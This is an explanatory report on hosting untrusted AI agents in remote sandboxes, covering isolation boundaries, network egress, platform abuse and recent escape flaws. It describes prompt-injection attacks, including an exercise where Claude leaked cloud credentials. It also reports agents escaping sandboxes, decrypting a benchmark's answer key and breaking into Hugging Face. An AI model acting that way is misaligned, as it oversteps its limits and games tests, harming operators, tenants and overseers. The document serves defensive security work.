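# Hosting untrusted AI agents on shared infrastructure: isolation boundaries, network egress and platform abuse

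## What is a remote agent sandbox, and what makes hosting one risky?

A remote agent sandbox is an isolated computing environment on a provider's machines where an AI agent runs code. The agent is a language model that issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, repeating this until it judges the task finished. People use these sandboxes to write and test software, analyse data and operate desktop programs. AI companies also use them to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each. The agent needs isolation because usually nobody reviews its commands before they run.

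The operator is the organisation that runs the sandbox platform. A tenant is a customer, team or workload that shares the platform with others it has no reason to trust. Some operators supply both the agent and the sandbox, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Others, such as E2B, Modal and Daytona, rent out sandboxes and let the customer choose the model and the task, so they know much less about why a given command is running.

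### One task from request to deletion

Suppose a developer opens a web page and asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The request goes to the control plane, the services that run outside the sandboxes and create them, hold credentials and enforce policy. The control plane has to find room on a host, a physical or virtual machine that runs many sandboxes. *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds*, by Modal engineers Weld and Adams, explains how their platform does this. A scheduling server picks a host from a cached list of hosts and their free capacity, then contacts it directly. The host starts the sandbox if it still has room. The median wait before the customer's code can run is under half a second.

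On Anthropic's service, the sandbox is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files, processes and devices). Each session gets a new one with about 4 virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk. The service copies the developer's code into it from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. If the developer has written a setup script, the script then runs with full administrator rights and typically fetches packages, which are libraries of other people's code, from public registries. After this setup, the agent starts. It reads the code, edits files, runs the tests and fetches more packages if it needs them.

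Egress is network traffic that leaves a sandbox. By default, Anthropic allows egress only to destinations on an allowlist, which includes the common package registries. The developer's GitHub password or token stays outside the sandbox, which holds only a limited credential. A proxy (a server that relays traffic) swaps that credential for the real one on the way to GitHub. This kind of proxy is a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that adds a secret to approved requests so that the agent never holds it. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes a stricter default for Codex. Setup scripts have internet access and can read secrets, but the service removes the secrets and turns off internet access before the agent takes over.

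When the agent reaches a stopping point, it pushes its changes to GitHub as a separate branch for the developer to review. After a few minutes without activity, the service pauses the sandbox's virtual machine and saves its files, and it may later reclaim the machine. If the developer deletes the session, Anthropic permanently removes it and its data.

Some state outlives the session. Anthropic takes a snapshot of the disk after the setup script runs, keeps it for roughly seven days, and starts later sessions from that copy. OpenAI caches prepared containers for up to 12 hours and, for business customers, shares the cache among everyone with access to the same environment. A file that a setup script writes for one user can therefore appear in a colleague's sandbox hours later.

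### Local and remote sandboxes

Many developers instead run coding agents on their own laptops. The sandbox has a different job there, because the user's documents, saved passwords and access keys are already on the machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a local sandbox for Macs and separates two boundaries. The boundary between the agent and the laptop stops the agent from installing malware or deleting files that the user never shared with it. The boundary between the agent and the network stops it from leaking files that the user did share, or from attacking other people's systems. In Prasakis's informal survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, but the sample came largely from the researcher's own professional and university circles, so it is weak evidence about developers at large.

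Moving an agent from a user's laptop to a provider's servers protects most of what is on the laptop, but it makes customers who don't know each other share machines. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from late May 2026, describes the aim of its server-side sandboxes as "protecting our own infrastructure and each tenant from one another". Weld and Adams write that a million simultaneous sandboxes need "many tens of thousands" of hosts, which works out to perhaps ten to fifty sandboxes per host. The isolation boundary is the hardware and software that keep code in a sandbox from reaching the host and other tenants. Operators build it in several ways, including with microVMs, which are small virtual machines that have their own kernel and few emulated devices and are designed to start quickly. An escape occurs when code gains access to something beyond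 the boundary that the sandbox was meant to withhold.

A sandbox does not protect the agents inside it from each other. If a company puts two employees' agents in one sandbox, both agents can reach the same files and credentials. OpenAI therefore advises customers who host their own environments to separate them by user or workload.

Most of the available figures on how many sandboxes providers run come from the providers themselves, who have an interest in reporting large numbers. E2B reports 40,000 sandboxes a month in March 2024. It says its running total passed one billion on June 3, 2026 and two billion in October, and its website now claims more than three billion. The second billion took four to five months, or about seven to eight million starts a day. Modal says it runs millions of sandboxes a day and allows a single customer up to 50,000 at once. In September, InfoQ's *Beyond Kubernetes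 at Modal* (2026) described a test of a redesigned system in which Modal created a million sandboxes in under a minute and ran them all at once.

A single customer can use a very large number of sandboxes. Modal says that Lovable, a company whose product generates apps on request, used over a million in one promotional weekend, with up to 20,000 running at once. Daytona's chief executive told the podcast Latent Space that one customer runs almost 850,000 a day, and that training and testing AI models had grown from nothing to about half of Daytona's usage within months. Bernhardsson (2026) announced in *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D* that Modal's revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year. The research firm Sacra attributes about $300 million of that to sandboxes.

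These totals count sandbox starts, not how many sandboxes run at once or how many tenants use them. Each start is a chance for something to go wrong, so at seven million starts a day, a problem that affects one start in a million happens about seven times a day.

### Where bad behaviour comes from

The simplest case is a hostile customer who opens an account to do harm. This customer may direct an agent or type the commands themselves. Anthropic's category "user misuse" also covers carelessness, such as a user ordering a destructive command without understanding it.

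An honest customer's agent can also fall under someone else's control through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they were part of its task. This works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. The planted instructions may be in a web page or the description file of a software package. Gianluca Brindisi, who writes the security notebook Cloudberry Engineering, adds bug reports, since on many projects anyone can file one and an agent may be the first to read it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection among the reasons Codex works offline by default.

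Models have become fairly resistant to this, though a persistent attacker can still get through. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 tries and could adapt. The resistance also depends on where the instructions come from. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, but one of its setup steps was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because a legitimate user had supplied the instructions, nothing marked them as coming from someone else.

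Agents can also overstep without an attacker being involved. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. It expects more capable models to make fewer plain errors but be better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Prasakis cites the break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. A milder form of this behavior is common enough that Brindisi designed its sandbox to tell the agent when it blocks a connection, because an agent that gets no explanation may keep trying hard to reach the destination.

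### Why the operator often cannot tell them apart

Suppose code in a sandbox reads a file of access keys, compresses it and uploads it to an unfamiliar address. The cause could be someone stealing the keys, a web page containing malicious instructions for the agent, or an agent that decided a backup would be helpful. The operator sees the same file access and the same connection in each case. Anthropic says its own logs have this limitation. After a tampered document has steered an agent into sending data out, they show only a successful, authorised request.

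The conversation behind the command would settle the question, but an operator that only rents out sandboxes generally does not have it, because the model runs elsewhere. Good isolation makes the problem worse by hiding what happens inside the sandbox. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, their security teams found that the virtual machine containing the agent also kept their monitoring software from seeing inside. The account holder may also not be the one running the code. Modal's chief technology officer, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), said that in the July incident a customer had left open an access point that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes, and the rogue agent used it.

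Not knowing why an agent is hostile makes little difference to the design of the boundary. Prasakis assumes the agent fully controls everything inside the sandbox and calls the reason for its hostility "immaterial to the threat model". Similarly, Anthropic argues that nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox it never entered, whatever their motive.

The right response depends heavily on who or what caused the harm. Closing an account stops a hostile customer, at least until they sign up again. If an outsider hijacked the agent, closing the account punishes the customer for someone else's attack. If the model itself overstepped, closing the account does little, because the same model may be running in thousands of other tenants' sandboxes and may make the same choice in any of them.

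### What amplifies the risk

Brindisi's essay *How I Think About Agentic Risks* offers a way to reason about agents without first settling what their motives are. Risk has two parts, the probability of harm and its impact, and a risk amplifier is a property of a system that raises one or both. In an invented example, an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of leaking the information it holds, and a leak costs $10,000, so the expected loss is $1 per task. Letting the agent read arbitrary web pages might triple the probability, since more people can now plant instructions, which would raise the expected loss to $3. Also giving it the password to a customer database might make a leak a hundred times as costly, which would raise the expected loss to $300 even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic divides risk in the same way and thinks that training and safeguards have made failures less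 likely, while the possible damage grows with every new ability and permission.

In *On Sandboxing Agents*, Brindisi applies this to remote sandboxes and names the quality of the isolation boundary, the network egress topology and platform abuse as the factors that amplify the risk.

Boundary quality affects both the probability and the impact of an escape. The probability depends on the escape surface, which is every boundary interface that sandboxed code can reach and try to exploit. The impact depends on the blast radius, which is the set of tenants, data and systems that could be harmed if a given boundary fails. An operator can improve one and neglect the other, for example by putting a very strong boundary around a host that holds the keys to every customer's data.

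A sandbox's egress topology consists of every direct and indirect route from it to other systems. Routes that let an agent read untrusted material make hijacking more likely, and routes that let it send data increase the harm a hijacked agent can do. Indirect routes are easy to overlook. A transitive path reaches a forbidden destination through a permitted service, so an allowlist that includes a public file-storage site in effect lets the agent reach anyone with an account there.

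Platform abuse is the use of a sandbox's ordinary capabilities to harm the operator, other tenants or outsiders without escaping it. The computing time and internet connection that a customer pays for can also be used to attack a third party. Modal allows up to 50,000 simultaneous sandboxes, a convenience for honest customers that would also let a dishonest one mount a large attack.

The amplifiers overlap, since abuse that reaches outsiders needs an egress route, and an escape onto the host may bypass network rules that the host enforces. An operator can act on all of them without controlling which model a tenant runs. Tenants are in a weaker position, especially on the isolation boundary, which they mostly have to take on trust. Willison complained in May 2026 that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which leaves customers guessing how far to rely on them.

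## What separates one tenant's code from another's?

An agent fixing a failing test may open thousands of files. Every kind of sandbox has to allow this, but each handles a request to open a file through different code with different privileges, so following one request is a good way to compare them.

Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles a program's system calls. A program cannot read a disk by itself, so it makes a system call, a request that causes the processor to pause the program and run kernel code. To open a file, the kernel finds it, checks that the program may use it, and returns a file descriptor, a number the program uses for later reads and writes.

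### Containers

A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the Linux kernel shows a restricted view of the machine. When a program in a container opens a file, the system call goes to the host's kernel, which also serves every other tenant on that host. A system-call filter, called seccomp on Linux, checks whether the container may make this kind of call. Namespaces then determine what the file name refers to, since each container has its own tree of files, and the kernel's filesystem code carries out the call. Control groups cap the container's memory and processor time but don't control which files it opens.

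All of this code runs with the kernel's full privileges. An attacker who finds a serious flaw in any part the filter leaves reachable can take over the host and every sandbox on it. The security introduction for gVisor, Google's open-source alternative to ordinary containers, describes a program in this position as "only one system call away from host compromise".

A tighter filter reduces the danger but breaks programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites counts showing that a trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, plus 52 kinds of device-control command. An operator can write a filter to fit one known program, but doesn't know what coding agents will install next, and so has to leave most of the kernel reachable when hosting them.

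Newer kernel features give finer control over what sandboxed code can access, but the code still shares the host's kernel. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for developers' own machines that uses Landlock, a Linux feature that checks each file against a list of permitted paths. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles decisions that a fixed list cannot express. The host kernel still opens the file, and Wang and Zheng do not try to defend against kernel vulnerabilities.

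### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary process containing a reimplementation of much of Linux in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. When a sandboxed program tries to open a file, the host kernel diverts the call to the Sentry without carrying it out, and the Sentry looks up the name in its own tables. Some files exist only in the Sentry's memory, and for those the host opens nothing.

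To open a file on the host's disk, the Sentry originally had to send a request to the Gofer, a helper process outside the sandbox, which opened the file and passed back a descriptor. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that the Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls while using only 55 host calls itself. Those 55 did not include the call that opens files.

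This arrangement was slow, and in 2023 the project relaxed it by making a mode called directfs the default (gVisor, 2023). The Gofer now gives the Sentry descriptors for the sandbox's top-level directories at the start, and the Sentry opens the files below them itself. The Sentry's filter therefore has to permit the open call, but only in a form that refuses symbolic links, which could point outside the sandbox. The Sentry also receives the Gofer's power to override file permissions. The project says this design relies less on system-call filters and more on Linux's filesystem isolation. gVisor's *Security Model* still states the principle that the Sentry may not open new files on the host, and it mentions directfs as an exception even though directfs is now the default. Operators can restore the stricter arrangement by turning directfs off, which gVisor's *Filesystem* page describes as more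 secure and slower.

An attacker who exploits a bug in the Sentry controls a process that has few privileges and can make only a short list of host system calls. To reach other tenants, they need a second bug, in the host kernel code that handles those calls. The Sentry and the host kernel share no code, so the same mistake is unlikely to be in both.

### MicroVMs

A microVM runs its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which the processor confines to the microVM's memory. When a program in the microVM opens a file, the guest kernel finds the file, checks permissions and returns a descriptor. If the necessary data is already in the guest's memory, the host is not involved.

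Otherwise the guest kernel has to read its virtual disk. It writes a request for a numbered block into memory shared with the host and sends a signal, which makes the processor switch from guest to host code. KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, then passes the request to the virtual machine monitor, an ordinary process that imitates the machine's hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon wrote for its Lambda service, is one such monitor. It reads the block from a large file on the host and copies it into the guest's memory. The host receives block numbers but not the name of the file the guest is reading. Agache and colleagues chose this design for security, because sharing host directories would have exposed the host's large and complex filesystem code to the guest.

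A bug in the guest kernel gives the attacker control of their own virtual machine, which the design assumes they already have. A bug in Firecracker gives them control of the Firecracker process, but a wrapper called the jailer confines that process to a nearly empty directory and limits it to 24 system calls and 30 device-control commands, so they need another bug to get out. KVM is part of the host kernel and has no such second layer behind it. It had about 120,000 lines of code in 2020, and a single serious flaw there could give the attacker control of the host.

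Kata Containers applies the same idea to ordinary container images. It runs each pod, the unit in which the Kubernetes management system groups containers, in a light virtual machine with its own kernel (Podala Narasimha, 2026, *Containing the Autonomous Operator*). How much host code a file request can reach depends on the monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine. Agache and colleagues reported in 2020 that Kata was built on QEMU, a general-purpose monitor with more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 emulated devices. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines and emulated little more than a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller.

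### Language-level sandboxes

WebAssembly is a program format whose instructions include no system calls. A WebAssembly program can affect the outside world only through functions that its runtime (the software that executes it) provides. If one of these functions opens files, the runtime checks the request and makes the system call with its own privileges. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, works similarly. It can hold many isolates in one process, each with its own memory, and code in an isolate cannot open a file unless the operator has added a function for it.

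The runtime's compiler and those added functions are the boundary between tenants. A bug in either could let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the runtime's process, whose memory may also hold other tenants' data. Agache and colleagues note that sharing a process also makes tenants more vulnerable to side-channel attacks such as Spectre, which leak data through the processor's timing. Some systems therefore give each tenant a separate process, which an operator can also put in a container or virtual machine.

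Compatibility is the more immediate obstacle to language-level isolation. Amazon rejected the approach for Lambda because customers run arbitrary Linux programs, and coding agents do the same when they install compilers and run other people's test suites. Of the 22 agent sandboxes in a table by Prasakis, only two rely on a language runtime, and one of those also uses a container. Twelve give each sandbox its own kernel, seven share the host's kernel by default, and the table lists one, Daytona, as a mixture of containers and microVMs.

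### What makes a boundary good

The number of system calls and devices a sandboxed program can reach is a rough guide to how safe its boundary is. Fewer of them mean fewer places for bugs, but much depends on how complicated and how well used the code behind them is. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code paths. A boundary that needs only everyday reads and writes from the host may therefore be safer than its number of calls suggests, and one obscure device could add more risk than dozens of ordinary calls.

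What an attacker gains from a bug depends on the privilege of the code that contains it. A flaw in the host kernel's filesystem code and a flaw in gVisor's Sentry might be equally easy to exploit, but only the first gives the attacker control of the whole machine.

Extra layers help to the extent that they fail independently. As an invented example, suppose that in a given year an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable bug in the Sentry and a 10% chance of finding one in the host kernel calls that the Sentry can make. If the two are independent, the chance of having both is 1%. Now add a 2% chance of a flaw that defeats both layers at once, perhaps in the processor they share. The total becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%. A third software layer could not bring it below 2% if the shared flaw defeated that layer too. In practice, the host kernel enforces both the filters and the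 namespaces that confine the Sentry and Firecracker, so one suitable kernel bug could remove all of them.

Patching speed matters because a known flaw stays dangerous until the last affected host has the fix. An operator can give new sandboxes a corrected Sentry or Firecracker immediately, but fixing the host kernel, including KVM, usually means restarting or replacing the host. Amazon replaces its hosts with new ones started from an updated image, then audits the whole fleet to check that the patch has reached it. It also recycled each Lambda environment within 12 hours, so an old host would be empty within half a day if Amazon stopped sending it work. A service that promises sandboxes lasting for weeks has to interrupt them, move them, or leave them on an unpatched kernel.

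The last requirement is correct configuration, without which the others may not apply. gVisor's command for quick tests gives the sandbox read access to the host's entire filesystem. In Podala Narasimha's sample configuration for Kubernetes, one line selects gVisor, and without it the cluster would use its default runtime, normally a plain container. Other lines withhold the cluster's access token, forbid the administrator account and drop special privileges. The design principles in gVisor (2019) (defence in depth, least privilege, a small attack surface and secure defaults) cover most of these criteria but not patching.

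### Where the usual ranking misleads

Containers are commonly ranked as weakest, gVisor as stronger and microVMs as strongest, which is reasonable for default installations. Only one kernel separates an attacker in a container from the host, while gVisor and microVMs add further layers. Even the gVisor project calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of workload isolation.

Ranking gVisor against virtual machines is less certain than ranking either against plain containers, because the amount of code an attacker can reach varies greatly between virtual machines. Agache and colleagues cite a measurement in which QEMU needed up to 270 different host system calls, more than any other package in that version of Ubuntu. gVisor's Sentry needed 55. gVisor's *Security Model* adds that operators often leave the virtual machine's monitor process unsandboxed, so an attacker who breaks into it may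 face few further restrictions. The gVisor project has an interest in this comparison, but the argument follows from the design. A QEMU machine with dozens of devices and no jailer might well be easier to escape than a carefully configured gVisor sandbox.

Performance features can also move code back to the host side of the boundary, where bugs are more dangerous. The vhost optimisation handles virtual network traffic inside the host kernel instead of in the monitor. This is faster, but a bug in vhost exposes the kernel directly. Sharing a host directory with a virtual machine has a similar effect, because a server process on the host must safely interpret the file names and permissions in the guest's requests. Firecracker avoided this complexity by offering only block devices.

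An agent can also use shared files to affect code outside its sandbox without escaping. Docker's local sandboxes run each agent in a microVM but usually give it write access to the developer's working folder. The agent can then change a Git hook, a script that runs automatically on the developer's machine during ordinary work and does not appear in Git's normal list of changes. Supported agents can also share a folder of "skills", meaning instructions and scripts, so an agent in one sandbox may alter what an agent in another later runs. Docker's documentation describes this folder as read-only by default in one passage and writable by default in another. A customer would have to check which applies to their installation, because the use of microVMs does not determine whether the folder is writable.

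Graphics processors (GPUs) cause similar trouble because programs control them through large, specialised drivers. A container with a GPU uses the vendor's driver in the host kernel. gVisor's GPU support forwards selected commands to the same driver, which reopens some of the surface that the Sentry closes. With passthrough, a virtual machine controls the physical device without going through the host's driver, and a hardware unit restricts which memory the device can read or write. The device's firmware then becomes part of the boundary, and the operator has to clear data and undo altered settings before the next tenant receives the device. Several tenants can also share one GPU by taking turns, in which case the driver has to keep them apart. Some models support hardware partitions, which separate tenants more strongly. Firecracker's developers deleted GPU support from the code they started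 with, so the small boundary they describe does not apply to a microVM with a GPU attached.

Boundaries can be nested, too. Lambda originally ran each function in a container but gave every customer separate virtual machines, so virtual machines separated one customer from another. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes how the Chinese technology company runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents, and lists gVisor's ability to work inside ordinary virtual machines as one reason for choosing it. An attacker who escapes one of those sandboxes is still inside a virtual machine and must escape that as well to reach the physical host. How much this protects other tenants depends on whether they share the virtual machine.

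### What isolation costs

Operators accept weaker boundaries partly because stronger ones used to be slow and bulky. In the table below, the approximate start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, the file-opening times and gVisor's memory figure from Young and colleagues, and the other memory and disk figures from Agache and colleagues. The machines and tests differed, so only large differences are meaningful.

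| Boundary | Start-up (2026) | Extra memory per sandbox | File or disk access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker container | about 300 ms | no figure | 2.4 microseconds to open and close a file (2019) |
| gVisor | about 200 ms | 15 MB, a design target (2019) | 28 microseconds for an internal file, 518 through the Gofer (2019) |
| Firecracker | about 100 ms | about 3 MB, plus the guest kernel (2020) | 13,000 small reads a second, against over 340,000 on the bare disk (2020) |
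| QEMU | no figure | about 131 MB, plus the guest kernel (2020) | almost as fast as the bare disk for large reads and writes (2020) |

The container, the weakest of these boundaries, takes the longest to start. Much of the delay probably comes from the tools around the boundary, which unpack images and set up networks. In 2019, Young and colleagues found that creating and destroying a Docker container took 1.01 seconds with the ordinary runtime and only slightly longer, 1.12 seconds, with gVisor. The software inside a virtual machine can also affect startup time more than the choice of monitor does. Agache and colleagues found that Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to boot than their trimmed one, partly because it searched for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have. Sandlock, which needs neither an image nor a second kernel, starts in about 6 milliseconds. The time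 saved would be noticeable on a laptop where an agent starts a new sandbox for every command, but much less so on a hosted service that keeps one sandbox for a whole session.

Memory overhead was a serious problem for Lambda, whose functions could be as small as 128 MB. QEMU's 131 MB overhead would have doubled the memory each of those needed, while Firecracker added about 2%. Agent sandboxes are much larger, and for one with 16 GB, the size Anthropic provides, QEMU's overhead would be only 0.8%. Operators of large sandboxes therefore have little memory to save by choosing a small monitor, but they still have a security reason to prefer one.

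Cached files can waste more memory than the monitor does. A guest kernel keeps its own copies of recently read data, which may duplicate copies on the host, whereas the Sentry leaves more of this caching to the host and can return memory while running. According to gVisor's documentation, another drawback of virtual machines is that their resources must be reserved in advance. That doesn't seem to be true in general, since Agache and colleagues report that Amazon promised Lambda customers up to ten times the processor and memory capacity its hosts had. This works when most sandboxes are idle at any moment, as agents often are while they wait for a model's answer.

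File access used to be gVisor's greatest weakness. Opening and closing a file took 518 microseconds, so doing this for 100,000 files would take about 52 seconds, compared with a quarter of a second in an ordinary container. Directfs removed much of this delay. In gVisor's 2023 tests, it made looking up a file's details more than twice as fast and cut the time for realistic workloads by 12%. Large downloads ran at about a third of normal speed in the 2019 tests. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes slowdowns like this to less mature code, which can be improved, and separates them from overhead inherent in the design, such as the extra memory and the longer path of each call. Firecracker's slow disk reads in 2020 also came from its implementation, which handled requests one at a time, and its developers expected to fix this.

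gVisor has a further cost that speed tests don't show. A program that uses a Linux feature the Sentry lacks, or one it implements slightly differently, may fail. Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 programming tasks both in ordinary containers and in gVisor. At first 86.78% passed in containers and 85.18% in gVisor. After fixes, gVisor's rate rose to 86.91%, so the two were effectively equal. One of the bugs had made a common terminal program use 96.6% of a processor core while doing nothing. The final figure may flatter gVisor somewhat, because Tencent measured it on the same tasks that had guided the repairs, and unfamiliar software could expose other gaps. Even so, compatibility now looks like a weak reason for an operator to stay with plain containers.

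### Airlock and confidential virtual machines

All the boundaries so far depend on the host. An attacker who takes over the host can read the memory of every ordinary virtual machine on it and disable the software that controls what agents may do. A confidential virtual machine removes part of this dependence. The processor and a small layer of trusted firmware keep the host's kernel and monitor from reading or altering the machine's memory. They can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that lets a customer check what software the machine started with. AMD, Intel and Arm have each designed a version.

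This protects a tenant from the host but does little by itself to protect the host from a tenant. It also doesn't protect a supervisor (the software that enforces an agent's network and file rules) that runs in the same virtual machine as the agent, because an agent that gained control of the guest kernel could rewrite the rules or the logs.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026), a collaboration between Imperial College London and Microsoft, uses two confidential virtual machines for each agent. One runs the agent and its tools, and the other runs the supervisor. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card. When the agent opens a file, its guest kernel puts the request into memory that only the two machines can access, and the firmware notifies the supervisor's machine without involving the host. A server there checks the request against the user's file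 policy, refuses links that lead outside the permitted directory, carries out the operation and records it. Network connections follow a similar route. The supervisor also acts as the credential broker.

The design assumes that an attacker controls everything in the agent's machine, including its kernel, and that the host may be helping the attacker. It trusts the processor, the firmware with Airlock's additions, and all the software in the supervisor's machine, and it relies on the user to choose sensible policies. On these assumptions, the agent cannot escape the file and network rules, read the stored credentials or change the logs, and the host cannot read or forge what passes between the two machines. If the attacker later takes over the supervisor's machine as well, they can bypass the rules and read the credentials, but earlier log entries survive in an append-only external ledger.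 The last few seconds of some records could still disappear, but not the records of new encrypted web connections, because each connection waits until the ledger has recorded it.

The trusted part is not especially small. Airlock adds or changes about 12,600 lines of code, some of it outside the trusted part, but the supervisor's machine also runs a full Linux kernel and must process requests that the agent may have crafted to attack it. For speed, the prototype handles its socket traffic inside that kernel, the same tradeoff vhost makes on an ordinary host. Airlock moves the critical boundary to a narrower and better-protected place, but a bug there could still defeat it.

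Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, hardware or firmware flaws, denial of service, and harm done through permitted services. An agent allowed to use a website can therefore still misuse it. Timing and other covert channels remain possible, and stored files need separate protection against tampering. The design also leaves a risk for other tenants, because the agent's machine still switches into host code when it accesses certain emulated devices. If the agent exploited a bug in that code, Airlock would keep the user's credentials out of reach, but other tenants in ordinary virtual machines on that host would have no such protection.

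The performance figures are provisional because no commercial processor with Arm's confidential-computing features was available, so the researchers emulated them in software on a small development board. File operations lost no more than 14% of their speed, except for small writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue, whose throughput fell by 35%. Data moved between the agent and the supervisor 51–70% more slowly than when both ran in one virtual machine.

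Users would notice much less of this, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for a model. Across six runs of each of 12 tasks, time spent on local work rose by 33%, but average task time rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Recording every action in the external ledger raised it to 95 seconds, about 11% above the original time. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct. They gave the supervisor's machine one of the three virtual processors and 1 GB of the 3 GB of memory. A test with one agent on one board cannot show how far that share could shrink, which would matter a great deal to a provider with tens of thousands of hosts.

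## How often do boundaries fail, and can AI agents break them?

Evidence on how often isolation boundaries fail comes from flaws that vendors and researchers disclose, and from experiments in which an AI agent tries to escape. Neither gives a rate of escapes per sandbox, because attackers may never have used a disclosed flaw, and researchers choose an experiment's conditions and sometimes plant the flaw themselves. The evidence is better on which failures occur and how quickly agents have learned to exploit them.

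### Four ways a boundary can fail

The most familiar failure is a flaw in the boundary's code. The host's kernel or the virtual machine monitor mishandles a request from the sandbox, and the program that sent it gains access it should not have. OtterSec's *From virtio-snd 0-Day to Hypervisor Escape* (2026), a security company's write-up, describes a reliable escape from QEMU to its host through the code that imitates a sound card. The flaw was a zero-day, which means that someone could exploit it before a fix existed. A coding agent doesn't need a sound card, so an operator could have avoided the exposure by leaving the device out.

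A boundary is misconfigured when its code works as designed but someone has set it to allow too much, for example by giving a container control of the service that creates other containers. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source agents that attack computer systems to test their security. The researchers switched on the strongest optional protections each product offered. They then played the owner of the system under attack, tricked each agent into running their code, and compromised the user's machine in 10 of the 12 cases. Three of those ten products had no sandbox, so the attack succeeded against seven of the nine that used containers. The researchers blame excessive privileges and weak separation between components. These tools run on their users' own machines, so the result is weak evidence about commercial hosts, but it suggests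 that people who build security tools often get container settings wrong.

An attack can also succeed without breaking the boundary, when a trusted program outside it acts on what the sandbox produced. One example is the altered Git hook that a developer's machine later runs. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that leading coding agents were open to this general kind of attack. On a hosted service, a management tool might copy files out of a container and mishandle a malicious one. In the July incident at OpenAI, the weak point was a proxy that stored software packages for the sandboxes, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, and a stronger virtual machine would not have fixed it.

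The remaining kind of failure is a side channel, which leaks data through shared hardware even when the boundary's software works correctly. Processors use stored information about past behaviour to predict which instructions a program will run next. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that works because many processors did not fully separate this information between a virtual machine and the host process that manages it. On one generation of AMD processors, code in a virtual machine could read that process's memory at 32 bytes a second. Copying 16 GB at that rate would take about 16 years, but an encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, so the attack is practical for someone who can locate the key.

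VMScape reads from the host's managing process, not directly from a neighbouring tenant, but that process may hold secrets not meant for tenants. The fix makes the processor clear its stored guesses before returning to the managing process. CyberBivash (2025), a security blog, lists public clouds among those that should install the fix first and warns that the attack leaves no distinctive trace in the operating system. An operator would therefore have to confirm that every host has the fix, because the operator could not count on noticing an attack.

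### The record for 2025 and 2026

Several of the most informative recent cases come from an experiment described in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, in which Dinaburg (2026) set an AI agent to escape from a virtual machine and listed the flaws it used. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* covers a Linux flaw that affected Anthropic's desktop agent, and Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) covers a flaw in KVM. The table lists these flaws with two notable container flaws from 2025, and includes CVE numbers (identifiers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) where they exist.

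| Component | Flaw | When a fix arrived |
|---|---|---|
| runc, which starts containers for Docker and Kubernetes | Three container escapes, disclosed in November 2025 | The same day |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs | Container escape (CVE-2025-23266), reported to NVIDIA in May 2025 | July 2025, about two months later |
| Linux kernel | Program gains higher privileges (CVE-2026-46331) | Mid-June 2026, but SC Media UK described some users as still exposed in late July |
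| Linux kernel on the host | "Januscape" (CVE-2026-53359), disclosed in summer 2026 | Available by August, but not yet installed on Dinaburg's machine |
| libslirp, a networking library for QEMU | CVE-2026-9539 | Fixed by the library's developers, but missing from Debian 12 in late August 2026 |
| QEMU | Flaw in a feature for old versions of Windows, found in August 2026 | None on 26 August; a patch existed by 6 September |
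| KVM | Escape to full control of the host, confirmed on 3 October 2026 | No patch details public two days later, according to Firerun |

Counting entries like these is a poor way to rank products, because the count depends partly on how hard researchers have looked. Neither gVisor nor Firecracker's own code appears, but researchers have probably spent far more effort on the Linux kernel, which runs on vastly more machines. Rewards also change the count, so a product that nobody pays people to attack will look safer than it is. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications and agent sandboxes, opened a $1 million reward pool in August 2026 and had announced a serious KVM flaw by October.

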